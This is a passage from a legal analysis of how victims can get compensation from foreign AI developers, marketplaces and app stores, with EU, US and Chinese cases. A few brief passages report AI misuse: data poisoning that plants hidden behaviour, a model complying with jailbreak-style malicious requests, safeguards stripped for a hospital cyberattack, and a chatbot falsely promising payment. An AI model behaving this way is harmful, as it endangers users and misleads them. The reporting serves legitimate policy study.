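The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the Product Liability Directive. The proposal would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. The Munich hospital might have used these rules to sue over its deleted records. But the rules would not have given it another defendant in the EU, so a developer in Hangzhou would have been no easier to reach.

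The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the governments and the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Members of the European Parliament still contested the decision in a debate in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called it a "big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be brought back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules.

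The AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI, but gives victims no general right to damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system. According to Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development too. That could help people harmed before a product reaches the market, whom the Product Liability Directive may not protect. It would help people harmed by developers with no presence in Europe only if it also gave them somebody in Europe to sue.

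### Which member states have transposed the directive

By early December 2026, at least four of the 27 member states had adopted the laws needed to implement the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview from less than four months before the deadline, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. It counted twelve states with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on October 8, and that the official gazette published it on October 27. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4.

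Sweden will probably apply the directive a few weeks late. The parliamentary notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) reports that a committee backed the new product liability bill in November, but the bill would take effect on January 1, 2027.

The directive generally bars member states from giving victims more or less protection than it provides, but Denmark plans to keep an additional rule for distributors. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Danish draft makes distributors liable unless they can show that nobody, including firms further up the supply chain, was negligent. A Danish distributor might then have to pay for a foreign developer's negligence even if it had promptly named an importer. Another law firm, Reed Smith, expects disputes over whether the directive allows this.

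A victim cannot use a directive directly against a private company, so until Spain passes its law, a patient in Madrid can't rely on the directive to sue a developer's authorised representative. She could sue an importer under Spain's existing law, but might have to persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product. If she lost compensation because of the delay, she might be able to claim it from the Spanish government. The Commission can also take late governments to court, but it starts with a formal letter. Governments had two months to reply to the letters it sent over other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

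## Foreign models that anyone can download

MiniMax had American subscribers, and Taishan had affiliates that traded in the United States. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have neither. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers. A business in Ohio can use such a model for years without paying the developer, signing a contract with it or sending it any data. The developer can't recall the copies, so a court order to stop serving Americans would achieve little.

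The developer usually uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, a New York company. A fine-tuner may then train the model further for a particular job. Quartz reports, for example, that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, under a licensed partnership. A cloud provider runs the original or altered model on its servers and charges customers to use it. A deployer uses the model in its business or builds it into an app, and a user types in requests. Someone with a powerful enough computer can also download a model and run it without involving any company after the hosting site.

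### American use of Chinese open models

In September 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 400 people in charge of AI spending at American companies for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Chinese models accounted for 89% of what these companies spent on open models, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Moonshot's Kimi models alone accounted for 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most used Western model, accounted for 7%.

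However, open models made up only 4% of American companies' spending on models, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), another Chinese article on the survey. Their share of use is larger, because they cost less. Menlo put their average price at about $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, 4% of the spending buys about 18% of the tokens.

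The Chinese share is much higher on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to the model they choose. Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% every week from early February to early July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). By mid-July the share had reached a record 58%, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate how common these models are in American business.

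Many American users never download the weights. They pay a hosting company to run the model, which keeps their data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for such platforms in July, up from 4.5% in January. This helps victims because it adds an American company to the supply chain. But as 凤凰网 notes, the Chinese developers do not profit from this American spending, so a court would find little money going to them.

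### Liability for a free model

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that releasing a model openly does not protect its developer from lawsuits, contrary to a common assumption. Choi, a law professor, traces that assumption to charitable immunity, an old rule that excused charities from paying for their negligence. Most American states abandoned the rule during the twentieth century, so a charitable hospital that carelessly injures a patient can generally expect to pay. In Choi's view, the developer of a free model still has to take reasonable care, even if the model does the public a great deal of good.

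An earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), makes a similar case for donated software by comparing it with tainted food and blood. It also acknowledges the practical difficulty that contributors to open software are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) would hold open models to the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that nobody can say what reasonable care requires of an open developer, because the emerging customs come mostly from closed developers. Developers might then stop releasing capable models openly.

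Product liability covers only those who sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. A developer may give a model away to increase demand for something it sells, as Alibaba might with Qwen, and Ramakrishnan thinks a court could arguably treat this as commercial distribution. If the developer had no such motive, a victim would almost certainly have to rely on negligence, which doesn't require a sale. Because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies after release, much of the argument in a negligence case would be about how well it tested the model beforehand.

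Negligence also covers the theft of a model that its developer never released. Suppose an employee steals a dangerous model from a laboratory with poor security, and somebody then uses it to kill people. Product liability doesn't apply because the laboratory didn't sell or distribute the model. Courts sometimes refuse to hold a careless company responsible for another person's crime, but they are less likely to refuse when the stolen item is very dangerous. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use. If thieves published an American developer's model from abroad, that developer might be the only defendant the victims could reach.

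*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, sets out several defenses that developers still have. Open-source licenses almost always disclaim liability, and tort law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. A developer can also argue that it gave up control of the model and so did not cause what a stranger later did with it. As a result, publishing a dangerous model, which nobody can undo, may carry less legal risk than keeping some control over it. A disclaimer shouldn't bind a victim who never accepted the license, but the causation argument would apply to any victim.

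None of this gives an Ohio court jurisdiction over a developer in Hangzhou. Uploading a model to an American hosting site is a contact with the United States, but a weak one for a suit over an injury in Ohio. If the developer also sold subscriptions to the same model in Ohio, the victim could rely on the *Ford* decision, in which the Supreme Court allowed suits over cars that Ford had first sold in other states. A developer that only published the weights would probably be outside the court's jurisdiction.

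### Hosting sites and Section 230

Hugging Face is much easier to sue than a foreign developer. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes that Congress extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, though Fedasiuk is unsure how much checking a hosting site should have to do. The article says that the firm Pillar Security reported a way to hide malicious instructions in a common type of model file, and that Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security problem.

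Nobel and colleagues discuss a narrower approach, in which courts would hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented. A site that ignored a reliable warning about a sabotaged file would be an obvious candidate for liability, but it would be much harder to blame a site for storing an ordinary model that a criminal later used. The scholars also warn that liability could discourage companies from providing hosting at all.

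A hosting site's first defense would be Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. AOL used it in 1997 to defeat a claim over defamatory posts by its users. A hosting site would argue that the weights are information from the developer and that it only stores them. According to *Code as Content* (2025), Section 230's protection is unconditional, unlike that of the EU's notice-and-takedown rules, so an American host may keep it even after a complaint.

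A victim would reply that the suit is about a dangerous product rather than published information. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai police uploaded models, write that models are hard to classify because they can contain content but are also tools with open-ended uses. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed. Section 230 didn't apply because the claim concerned Snap's own design. A hosting site usually hasn't designed the models it stores, so its defense would be stronger than Snap's.

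Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so it would not shield a host from film studios suing over copied characters. Congress could also create an exception for AI models. But Long, Tetruashvily and Ramaswami warn that lawmakers who rewrite Section 230 with social media in mind could badly damage the sites where programmers share code, and many of those sites also carry models.

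### Companies that run or adapt the model

A cloud provider that runs a model and sells its answers has a weaker claim to this protection. Chinmayi Sharma, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users say, but not for what the platforms generate themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that a chatbot's answer fits the law badly because the user only asks the question, the developer builds the model but doesn't choose the words, and the model isn't a legal person.

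If a court rejected the Section 230 defense, a victim could sue the cloud provider for offering the model without adequate testing or for commercially distributing a defective product. Both claims are weaker if the provider only rented out servers and the customer installed the model. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor that the security of users' data depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Who runs the server also matters to an injured person, because an American company running a Chinese model has money in the United States.

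Someone who fine-tunes a model and sells it is easier to hold responsible, because they have changed the product and can't fairly say they only passed on another company's work. Ramakrishnan is more sympathetic to a hobbyist who puts a free model into a free app. Product liability normally reaches every commercial seller in the chain, partly because sellers can press for safer products and spread the cost of injuries among their customers, which a hobbyist can't do. But courts also consider whether the defendant is the only one the victim can reach, so a hobbyist could be more likely to be held liable when the developer is out of reach.

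Deployers may save a lot by using Chinese models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 staff, switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's V4 in June 2026 and said its costs for running models fell by about 95%. Nobel and colleagues suggest that users of open models could have a duty to check the developer's documentation and any known vulnerabilities, and to check more thoroughly for riskier uses. A deployer that made these checks would meet that duty, but section 302 of the AI LEAD Act could still make it pay if the developer was absent.

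### A furnace explosion and an attack on a hospital

Suppose a company in Cincinnati downloads a free model from a developer in Hangzhou. It fine-tunes the model on furnace manuals and sells it to homeowners as a repair assistant for $15 a month. The assistant tells a customer to relight her furnace before leaked gas has cleared. The explosion burns her, and she sues for $2 million.

The customer has no trouble with jurisdiction, because the company is in Ohio. The company would probably dispute that its software is a product, since Ohio's product liability statute covers only tangible property. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to treat software as a product. Ramakrishnan cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one. The customer could also claim negligence if the company never tested the assistant on dangerous repairs.

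Blaming the original model would be a weak defense. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick responsible for a defective wheel that it had bought from another manufacturer, because it should have inspected the wheel. The customer would have a harder case if the flaw were hidden. Fedasiuk cites research in which as few as 250 planted documents created a hidden behavior in a mid-sized model, and ordinary tests can miss such flaws. If the company had tested the assistant properly and found nothing, the customer would probably need strict liability to win.

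If she wins, the company could pay $500,000 from its assets and its insurer could pay $1 million under a policy that covers the accident, leaving her $500,000 short. The company would have little chance of recovering anything from the developer in Hangzhou, because it got the model for free under a license that disclaimed liability. It might recover something from any firm it had hired to do the fine-tuning. In Menlo's survey, 91% of developers who trained models further relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网.

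Suppose a criminal downloads the same model, strips out its safeguards and runs it on a home computer to help break into a hospital's network in Ohio. The attack costs the hospital $4 million. The criminal is liable but probably does not have $4 million, and the police may never find them. The hospital has no cloud provider or fine-tuning company to sue. Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act would not help, because the only deployer is the criminal.

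The hosting site would rely on Section 230 and argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. The developer would object to jurisdiction and add that the criminal could have used another model. The hospital would therefore probably bear the loss, unless it had bought insurance against cyberattacks. Patients whose records leaked could also sue it for poor security.

The hospital would be better off if the developer were Californian, but it could still lose. It would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the attack even though the criminal removed the model's safeguards. It might have to argue that the developer should never have published the weights, and courts tend to avoid deciding that kind of question in negligence cases. Openly releasing a model therefore protects domestic developers too, although they would still have to pay for a legal defense.

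### Whether users would move out of reach

Fedasiuk thinks a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable, because dozens of sites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. Liability for American hosts could have a similar weakness, because every extra check would give developers a reason to use a less regulated site, possibly a Chinese one that screens nothing. Fedasiuk still favors some liability, since it would deter casual attackers and leave somebody answerable after a successful attack.

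MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, is more optimistic about a ban on models that fail safety tests. Users generally download models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still find banned models, but compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. A ban would still make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses. MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China to deal with hosts and cloud providers abroad.

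Their disagreement matters less for the furnace company than for the criminal. The company wants a cheap, legal model and reliable service, so it would probably switch to another model if American clouds dropped this one. The criminal would not mind using an obscure foreign site. But criminals still have some need for cloud providers, because the largest open models require far more computing power than a home computer has. Pressure on clouds could make those models harder to misuse, but it would not affect smaller models that people had already downloaded.

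Unlike a ban, liability would also let a host such as Hugging Face keep a model if the developer provided insurance or a guarantee, and remove it if the developer refused. That would put pressure on a developer with no American presence or income if it wanted American users. But a university laboratory might be unable to provide a guarantee, and its models could disappear from the site while a rich company's stayed.

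Fedasiuk instead proposes that the Commerce Department set minimum safety standards for models on American clouds. In tests by a federal AI center, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Such a standard would apply before anyone was hurt, and cloud providers could follow it without waiting for courts to decide what reasonable care means.

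Rules against publishing weights could face First Amendment challenges, because a federal court treated computer source code as protected speech in the 1990s. Scholars disagree about whether weights deserve the same protection. Rozenshtein, who wrote *Untangling AI Openness* with Nobel and Sharma, has argued elsewhere that there is no general constitutional right to distribute them. Rules for cloud services that run models would be easier to defend than a ban on publication. Governments have had foreign apps removed from app stores, but that wouldn't stop people from running a model they had already downloaded.

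### Suing the developer in China

An American victim could also sue the developer in China. Chinese courts have jurisdiction over companies based there, and the victim could collect a Chinese judgment from the developer's Chinese accounts without first having another court recognize it. But the victim would have to hire Chinese lawyers and would lack the broad access to the developer's documents that American courts allow.

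A ruling from January 2026 suggests that winning would be difficult. A user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave the wrong address for a campus. It then promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and told the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did and lost. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability did not apply. The user had to prove that the company was at fault, and the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

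The same court was tougher on a company that had adapted an open model. Its platform let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the rights holder sued. The court held the platform partly responsible for the copyright infringement. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the judges emphasized that the company had modified the model for particular uses and profited from the results. The company therefore had a duty to understand what its service produced and take reasonable precautions.

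On this reasoning, a Chinese company that fine-tuned a model and sold it to Americans would be easier to hold liable than the developer of the original. Both cases concerned companies running a service. A developer that only published weights could argue that it had no control over the attack on the hospital and made no money from it. The Ultraman ruling also relied partly on China's rules for generative AI services, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so the hospital might be unable to rely on those rules.

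A Chinese court might apply Ohio law instead, because China's choice-of-law statute generally selects the law of the place where the tort occurred. The hospital would then avoid the Hangzhou court's view of Chinese product law, but it would still have to prove that releasing the model was careless and caused the attack.

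## Acting through app stores and marketplaces: DeepSeek, Clearview AI and Amazon

App stores and online marketplaces distribute other companies' products, and the largest have offices and money in most of the countries where victims live. A government can use them to cut off users' access to a developer that has no presence in the country, and a court can make them pay the victim. European privacy regulators have tried cutting off access, with mixed results. American courts have considered whether distributors must pay mainly in lawsuits against Amazon.

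### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. On January 28, 2025, when millions of people had just downloaded the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that EU law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's formal order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The company said it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

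When the Garante checked on January 30, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. It also found that DeepSeek had broken the GDPR by not appointing a representative in the EU.

The Garante's order bound only DeepSeek, not the app stores or internet providers. DeepSeek had itself withdrawn the app, probably because of the inquiry, so the Garante overstated the order's effect when it announced in a press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it had blocked DeepSeek. The Garante threatened fines and criminal penalties for disobedience, but a company with no presence in Italy could ignore those too. DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January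 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can generate false information.

On May 6, 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from app stores in Germany, stop sending users' data to China or give the data the protection that EU law requires. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner could have fined DeepSeek, but a fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no establishment in the EU.

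Instead, on June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online platforms to review such reports. Both companies refused to remove it, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the commissioner's annual report. At the end of 2025 she was preparing a complaint through the stores' own appeal procedures. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an outside settlement body, but its decisions would not bind Apple or Google.

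The stores could refuse because a notice under the Digital Services Act is not an order. A platform that ignores a notice can lose its protection from liability for illegal content, but only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. The case against DeepSeek was harder to judge because it depended on how much access Chinese authorities have to personal data and whether DeepSeek's safeguards made up for it. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging such disputes, and warns that non-binding notices could leave an app illegal in one EU country and available in another.

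### What makes a store remove an app

Apple and Google acted much faster when they faced penalties under American law. In 2024 Congress passed a law forbidding app stores to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A store that disobeyed risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept the app through it. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could in theory have reached $850 billion. Both stores removed TikTok in January 2025 as the law took effect. President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement two days later, but the stores didn't restore the app until mid-February, when they had assurances from the Justice Department.

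Even then, removal stopped only new downloads and updates. TikTok was working again within a day for people who already had it. A chatbot is even harder to cut off, because its website can usually do everything the app does.

Removal can also work without penalties if the developer wants access to the market. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found problems with DeepSeek's handling of personal data. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads. Downloads resumed in late April, after it revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek changed its practices for Korea even though it told Italy that it was not subject to the law there, but it may have found Korea's demands easier to meet.

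DeepSeek's app was free, so the company lost users but little immediate income when the app left the Italian stores. A developer that sold subscriptions through the stores would have more to lose. If it earned €500,000 a month from German subscribers, three months of removal would cost it €1.5 million, and it might well pay a €1 million judgment to return. But the Berlin commissioner's request concerned data protection, not compensation, and the Digital Services Act has no procedure for removing an app because its developer owes a victim money.

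### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European regulators had even less leverage over Clearview AI. Clearview, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells access to the collection, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of someone, and the software finds others of the same person. The company has no establishment in the EU and told the Dutch regulator that it served only agencies outside the EU.

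Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for unlawfully processing people's data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with an order to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million on May 16, 2024, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), and issued four orders that in effect required it to stop operating in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* adds that continued violations could cost Clearview up to €5.1 million more.

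The fines from these four countries total €95.7 million. Clearview has not paid them, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. When France fined the company, its chief executive replied that it had no customers or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law (Fortune, 2024). Clearview also called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" (Tech Monitor).

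Clearview did appeal in the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the commissioner had no power to fine it. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was connected with monitoring people in the UK, which would normally bring a foreign company within British law. But Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought this put the company's work outside the law's subject matter.

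The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that a private company is not exempt from the GDPR merely because its customers are foreign governments. It also interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. The term can cover software that collects and sorts people's pictures for possible later use, even if no human is watching. It can also cover work that helps somebody else do the monitoring. An AI developer that scrapes Europeans' data to build profiles of them could therefore be subject to the law even if it has no European customers.

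The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law, but in December 2025 it let the company appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. In *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), Rijo explains that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. No judgment had appeared by early December, and the commissioner's power to impose the fine was still in dispute more than four years after it was issued.

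### Pursuing managers and customers

Because Clearview would not pay, the Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know about violations, have the authority to stop them and choose not to.

Austria's regulator ruled against Clearview in May 2023. According to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), it ordered the company to erase one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but the listed measures did not include a fine. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Prosecutors must still decide whether to act on the complaint.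 If they did, the managers would mainly face risks when traveling to Europe or keeping property there. Those risks might still matter more to an executive than a fine the company does not intend to pay.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned that organizations in the Netherlands that use Clearview could also expect heavy fines. The threat of fines is credible because the customers are local. It probably helped close the European market to Clearview, but it can't stop the company from collecting Europeans' photographs and selling searches to police elsewhere.

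### Fines and damages

Unlike damages, fines and removal orders do not compensate the people harmed. A fine normally goes to the state, so if Clearview had paid all €95.7 million, the people in its photographs would have received none of the money.

Clearview's refusal to pay its fines is also limited evidence about whether it could avoid paying damages. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and New York's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties but covers compensation. The GDPR lets people claim damages for harm caused by a violation, so a group of Germans could sue Clearview in Germany and try to collect in New York. If 10,000 people each won €500, the total would be €5 million, enough to justify hiring American lawyers. They would still have to convince a New York judge that the German court had jurisdiction over a company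 with no German office or customers.

They might then find that Clearview could not pay. Americans had already sued it over their own photographs, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement giving them a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. The stake was worth an estimated $52 million, which valued the company at about $225 million, so the four countries' fines were roughly half its value. A federal appeals court has since thrown out the settlement. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges called its benefits comparatively "meager" and wanted a representative of the nationwide class to have agreed to them.

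The regulators' experience helps predict when a developer will comply. Clearview did not need the European market, so it ignored the regulators there. DeepSeek gave up the Italian app stores but changed its policy to get back into the Korean ones. A court trying to collect damages would face the same differences between developers. It would also need the power to keep a developer out of the stores until it has paid its victims, a power that none of these regulators used.

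### Whether Amazon is a seller

Independent businesses, many of them in China, supply most of the items sold on Amazon. If a product injures someone and the seller can't be found, the victim may ask a court to hold Amazon strictly liable as a seller, just as a shop would be.

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from E-Life, the name used by a Hong Kong company. The battery exploded and burned her badly. She served the seller with a lawsuit, but it never appeared in court. Amazon argued that it only provided the website, but in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, charged Bolger for it, shipped it in an Amazon package and controlled the seller's contact with her. The court added that Amazon might be the only company in the chain that an injured customer could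 reach, and that it could press sellers for safer products.

*Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) went further. Kisha Loomis was burned when a hoverboard she had bought for her son caught fire while charging. The seller had shipped it from China, so Amazon had never stored or handled it. Another California appeals court held that Amazon could still be strictly liable because it had listed the hoverboard, taken the payment and kept a fee. One of the judges, John Wiley, added that once Amazon expected to pay for such accidents, it would find ways to prevent them.

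The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that her family had bought on Amazon, and the battery burned her throat. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote for a seller that never answered the lawsuit. The court held that a seller under Texas product liability law must have given up legal ownership of the product at some point. Amazon never owned the remote, so it was not a seller, no matter how much of the sale it handled.

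Texas has a stand-in rule for shops much like Ohio's, but it could not help the McMillans because it applies only to sellers. A legislature that wants stand-in liability to cover marketplaces therefore has to name them, because a court may otherwise decide that a marketplace isn't part of the supply chain.

The Ohio Supreme Court also ruled for Amazon, in *Stiner v. Amazon.com* (2020). Logan Stiner, an 18-year-old, died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought on the site. The court held that Amazon was not a supplier under Ohio law, largely because it had little control over the powder, which the seller had stored and shipped. An Ohio victim could therefore still argue that the ruling does not cover a product that passed through Amazon's warehouse.

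The California rulings seem better suited to absent sellers. Who owns a remote control in a warehouse has little to do with who can prevent the next injury. Amazon can remove a product from sale, withhold money from its seller and spread the cost of accidents over millions of purchases. The Texas court's test is easier to apply, though, and the court left it to the legislature to decide whether marketplaces should pay.

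### The 2024 recall order

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees most household goods, took a similar view of Amazon's role in July 2024. It had tested products from independent sellers, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Customers had bought more than 400,000 units, all of which Amazon had stored and shipped through its warehouse program.

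Amazon said it was only a logistics provider, which federal law exempts from a distributor's duties. The commission replied that the exemption covers companies that only store and transport goods, while Amazon also dealt with customers and had some control over prices and returns. It ruled that Amazon was a distributor and ordered it to plan how to warn buyers and give refunds or replacements. Amazon had already sent warnings and credited customers' accounts, which the commission found inadequate. In January 2025 the commission issued a final order setting out the steps Amazon had to take, and in March Amazon sued to overturn the order.

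The commission could not easily make foreign sellers carry out a recall, so it turned to the company that had shipped their products and knew who had bought them. Victims face the same difficulty in making foreign sellers act. However, a refund for a faulty detector does not compensate a family poisoned by carbon monoxide.

Under its own rules, Amazon has also paid valid claims of up to $1,000 since September 2021 for injury or property damage from products on its American site, and it may pay more if the seller doesn't respond. It also requires sellers to carry $1 million in liability insurance once their sales pass $10,000 in a month. A Shenzhen battery maker that can ignore a Californian judgment would find this requirement harder to ignore if Amazon checks for the policy and closes the accounts of sellers without one.

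### Whether app stores would have to pay

The reasoning in *Loomis* fits a paid AI app quite well. Apple reviews an app before listing it, delivers it to the customer's phone and can remove it later. If the customer subscribes through the store, Apple also collects the money and usually keeps 15% to 30%. Apple is in California even if the developer is in Hangzhou. The comparison is weaker if the developer takes payment on its own website, and weaker still if the app is free.

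The *McMillan* test would probably protect app stores completely, because customers usually get a license from the developer rather than ownership of the software. Apple's standard terms require developers to accept responsibility for product liability claims. These terms may help Apple recover money from a developer it can reach, but they shouldn't defeat a claim by a bystander who never agreed to them.

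The recall order would be little help against an app store, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission's powers cover physical articles and it based the order on Amazon's handling of the goods. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a store that clearly names the developer can usually avoid liability too.

A victim would also have to show that the app was a product, and courts have not settled whether apps are. The store would then raise Section 230 as a defense, as a model-hosting site would. The *Bolger* court rejected that defense because the claim concerned Amazon's own part in the sale. In 2025 a federal judge in California let plaintiffs sue Apple and Google over payments they had processed for allegedly illegal casino apps. A claim about a chatbot's harmful answers would be closer to the claims Section 230 bars, particularly if the store had only listed the app.

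Suppose a teenager in Ohio harms himself after using a foreign developer's chatbot, and his parents sue the app store. Ohio's product liability statute covers only tangible property, and after *Stiner* the parents would struggle to show that the store was a supplier. A family in California would have a better chance, especially if the son had paid for the chatbot through the store. In either state, the parents could add a negligence claim if the store had kept the app available after credible warnings that it was hurting children. The store would have a stronger Section 230 defense against that claim, however.

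If courts did make app stores pay, commissions from paid apps could probably cover the cost. A store charging 15% would earn about $3.6 million a year from a chatbot with 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month. If the chatbot caused a $5 million injury once every five years on average, the expected cost would be $1 million a year. The store could keep the app and still make money, or follow Amazon and require the developer to buy insurance. A free app with the same risk would bring in no commission, so the store would have good reason to remove it unless the developer was insured.

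## Insurance as a condition of entry: oil tankers

Amazon's rule that larger sellers must carry insurance resembles one that governments have applied to oil tankers since the 1970s. A shipowner can be as hard to sue as an AI developer in Hangzhou. A tanker that sinks and pollutes a French beach may be registered in Malta and belong to a company that owned nothing else, leaving the company with no assets to pay damages.

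After the Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, the British government had nobody in the country to sue. It waited until a sister ship called at Singapore, where a lawyer went aboard and fixed a writ to the mast. The owners eventually paid Britain and France £3 million. In 1969 governments agreed on a treaty that made compensation depend less on finding one of the owners' ships in port.

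### The Civil Liability Convention

IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reprints the current version of that treaty, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. The convention makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution on a member state's territory or in its waters, usually up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The owner has only a few defenses, such as war, sabotage by someone else, or a government's failure to maintain navigation lights.

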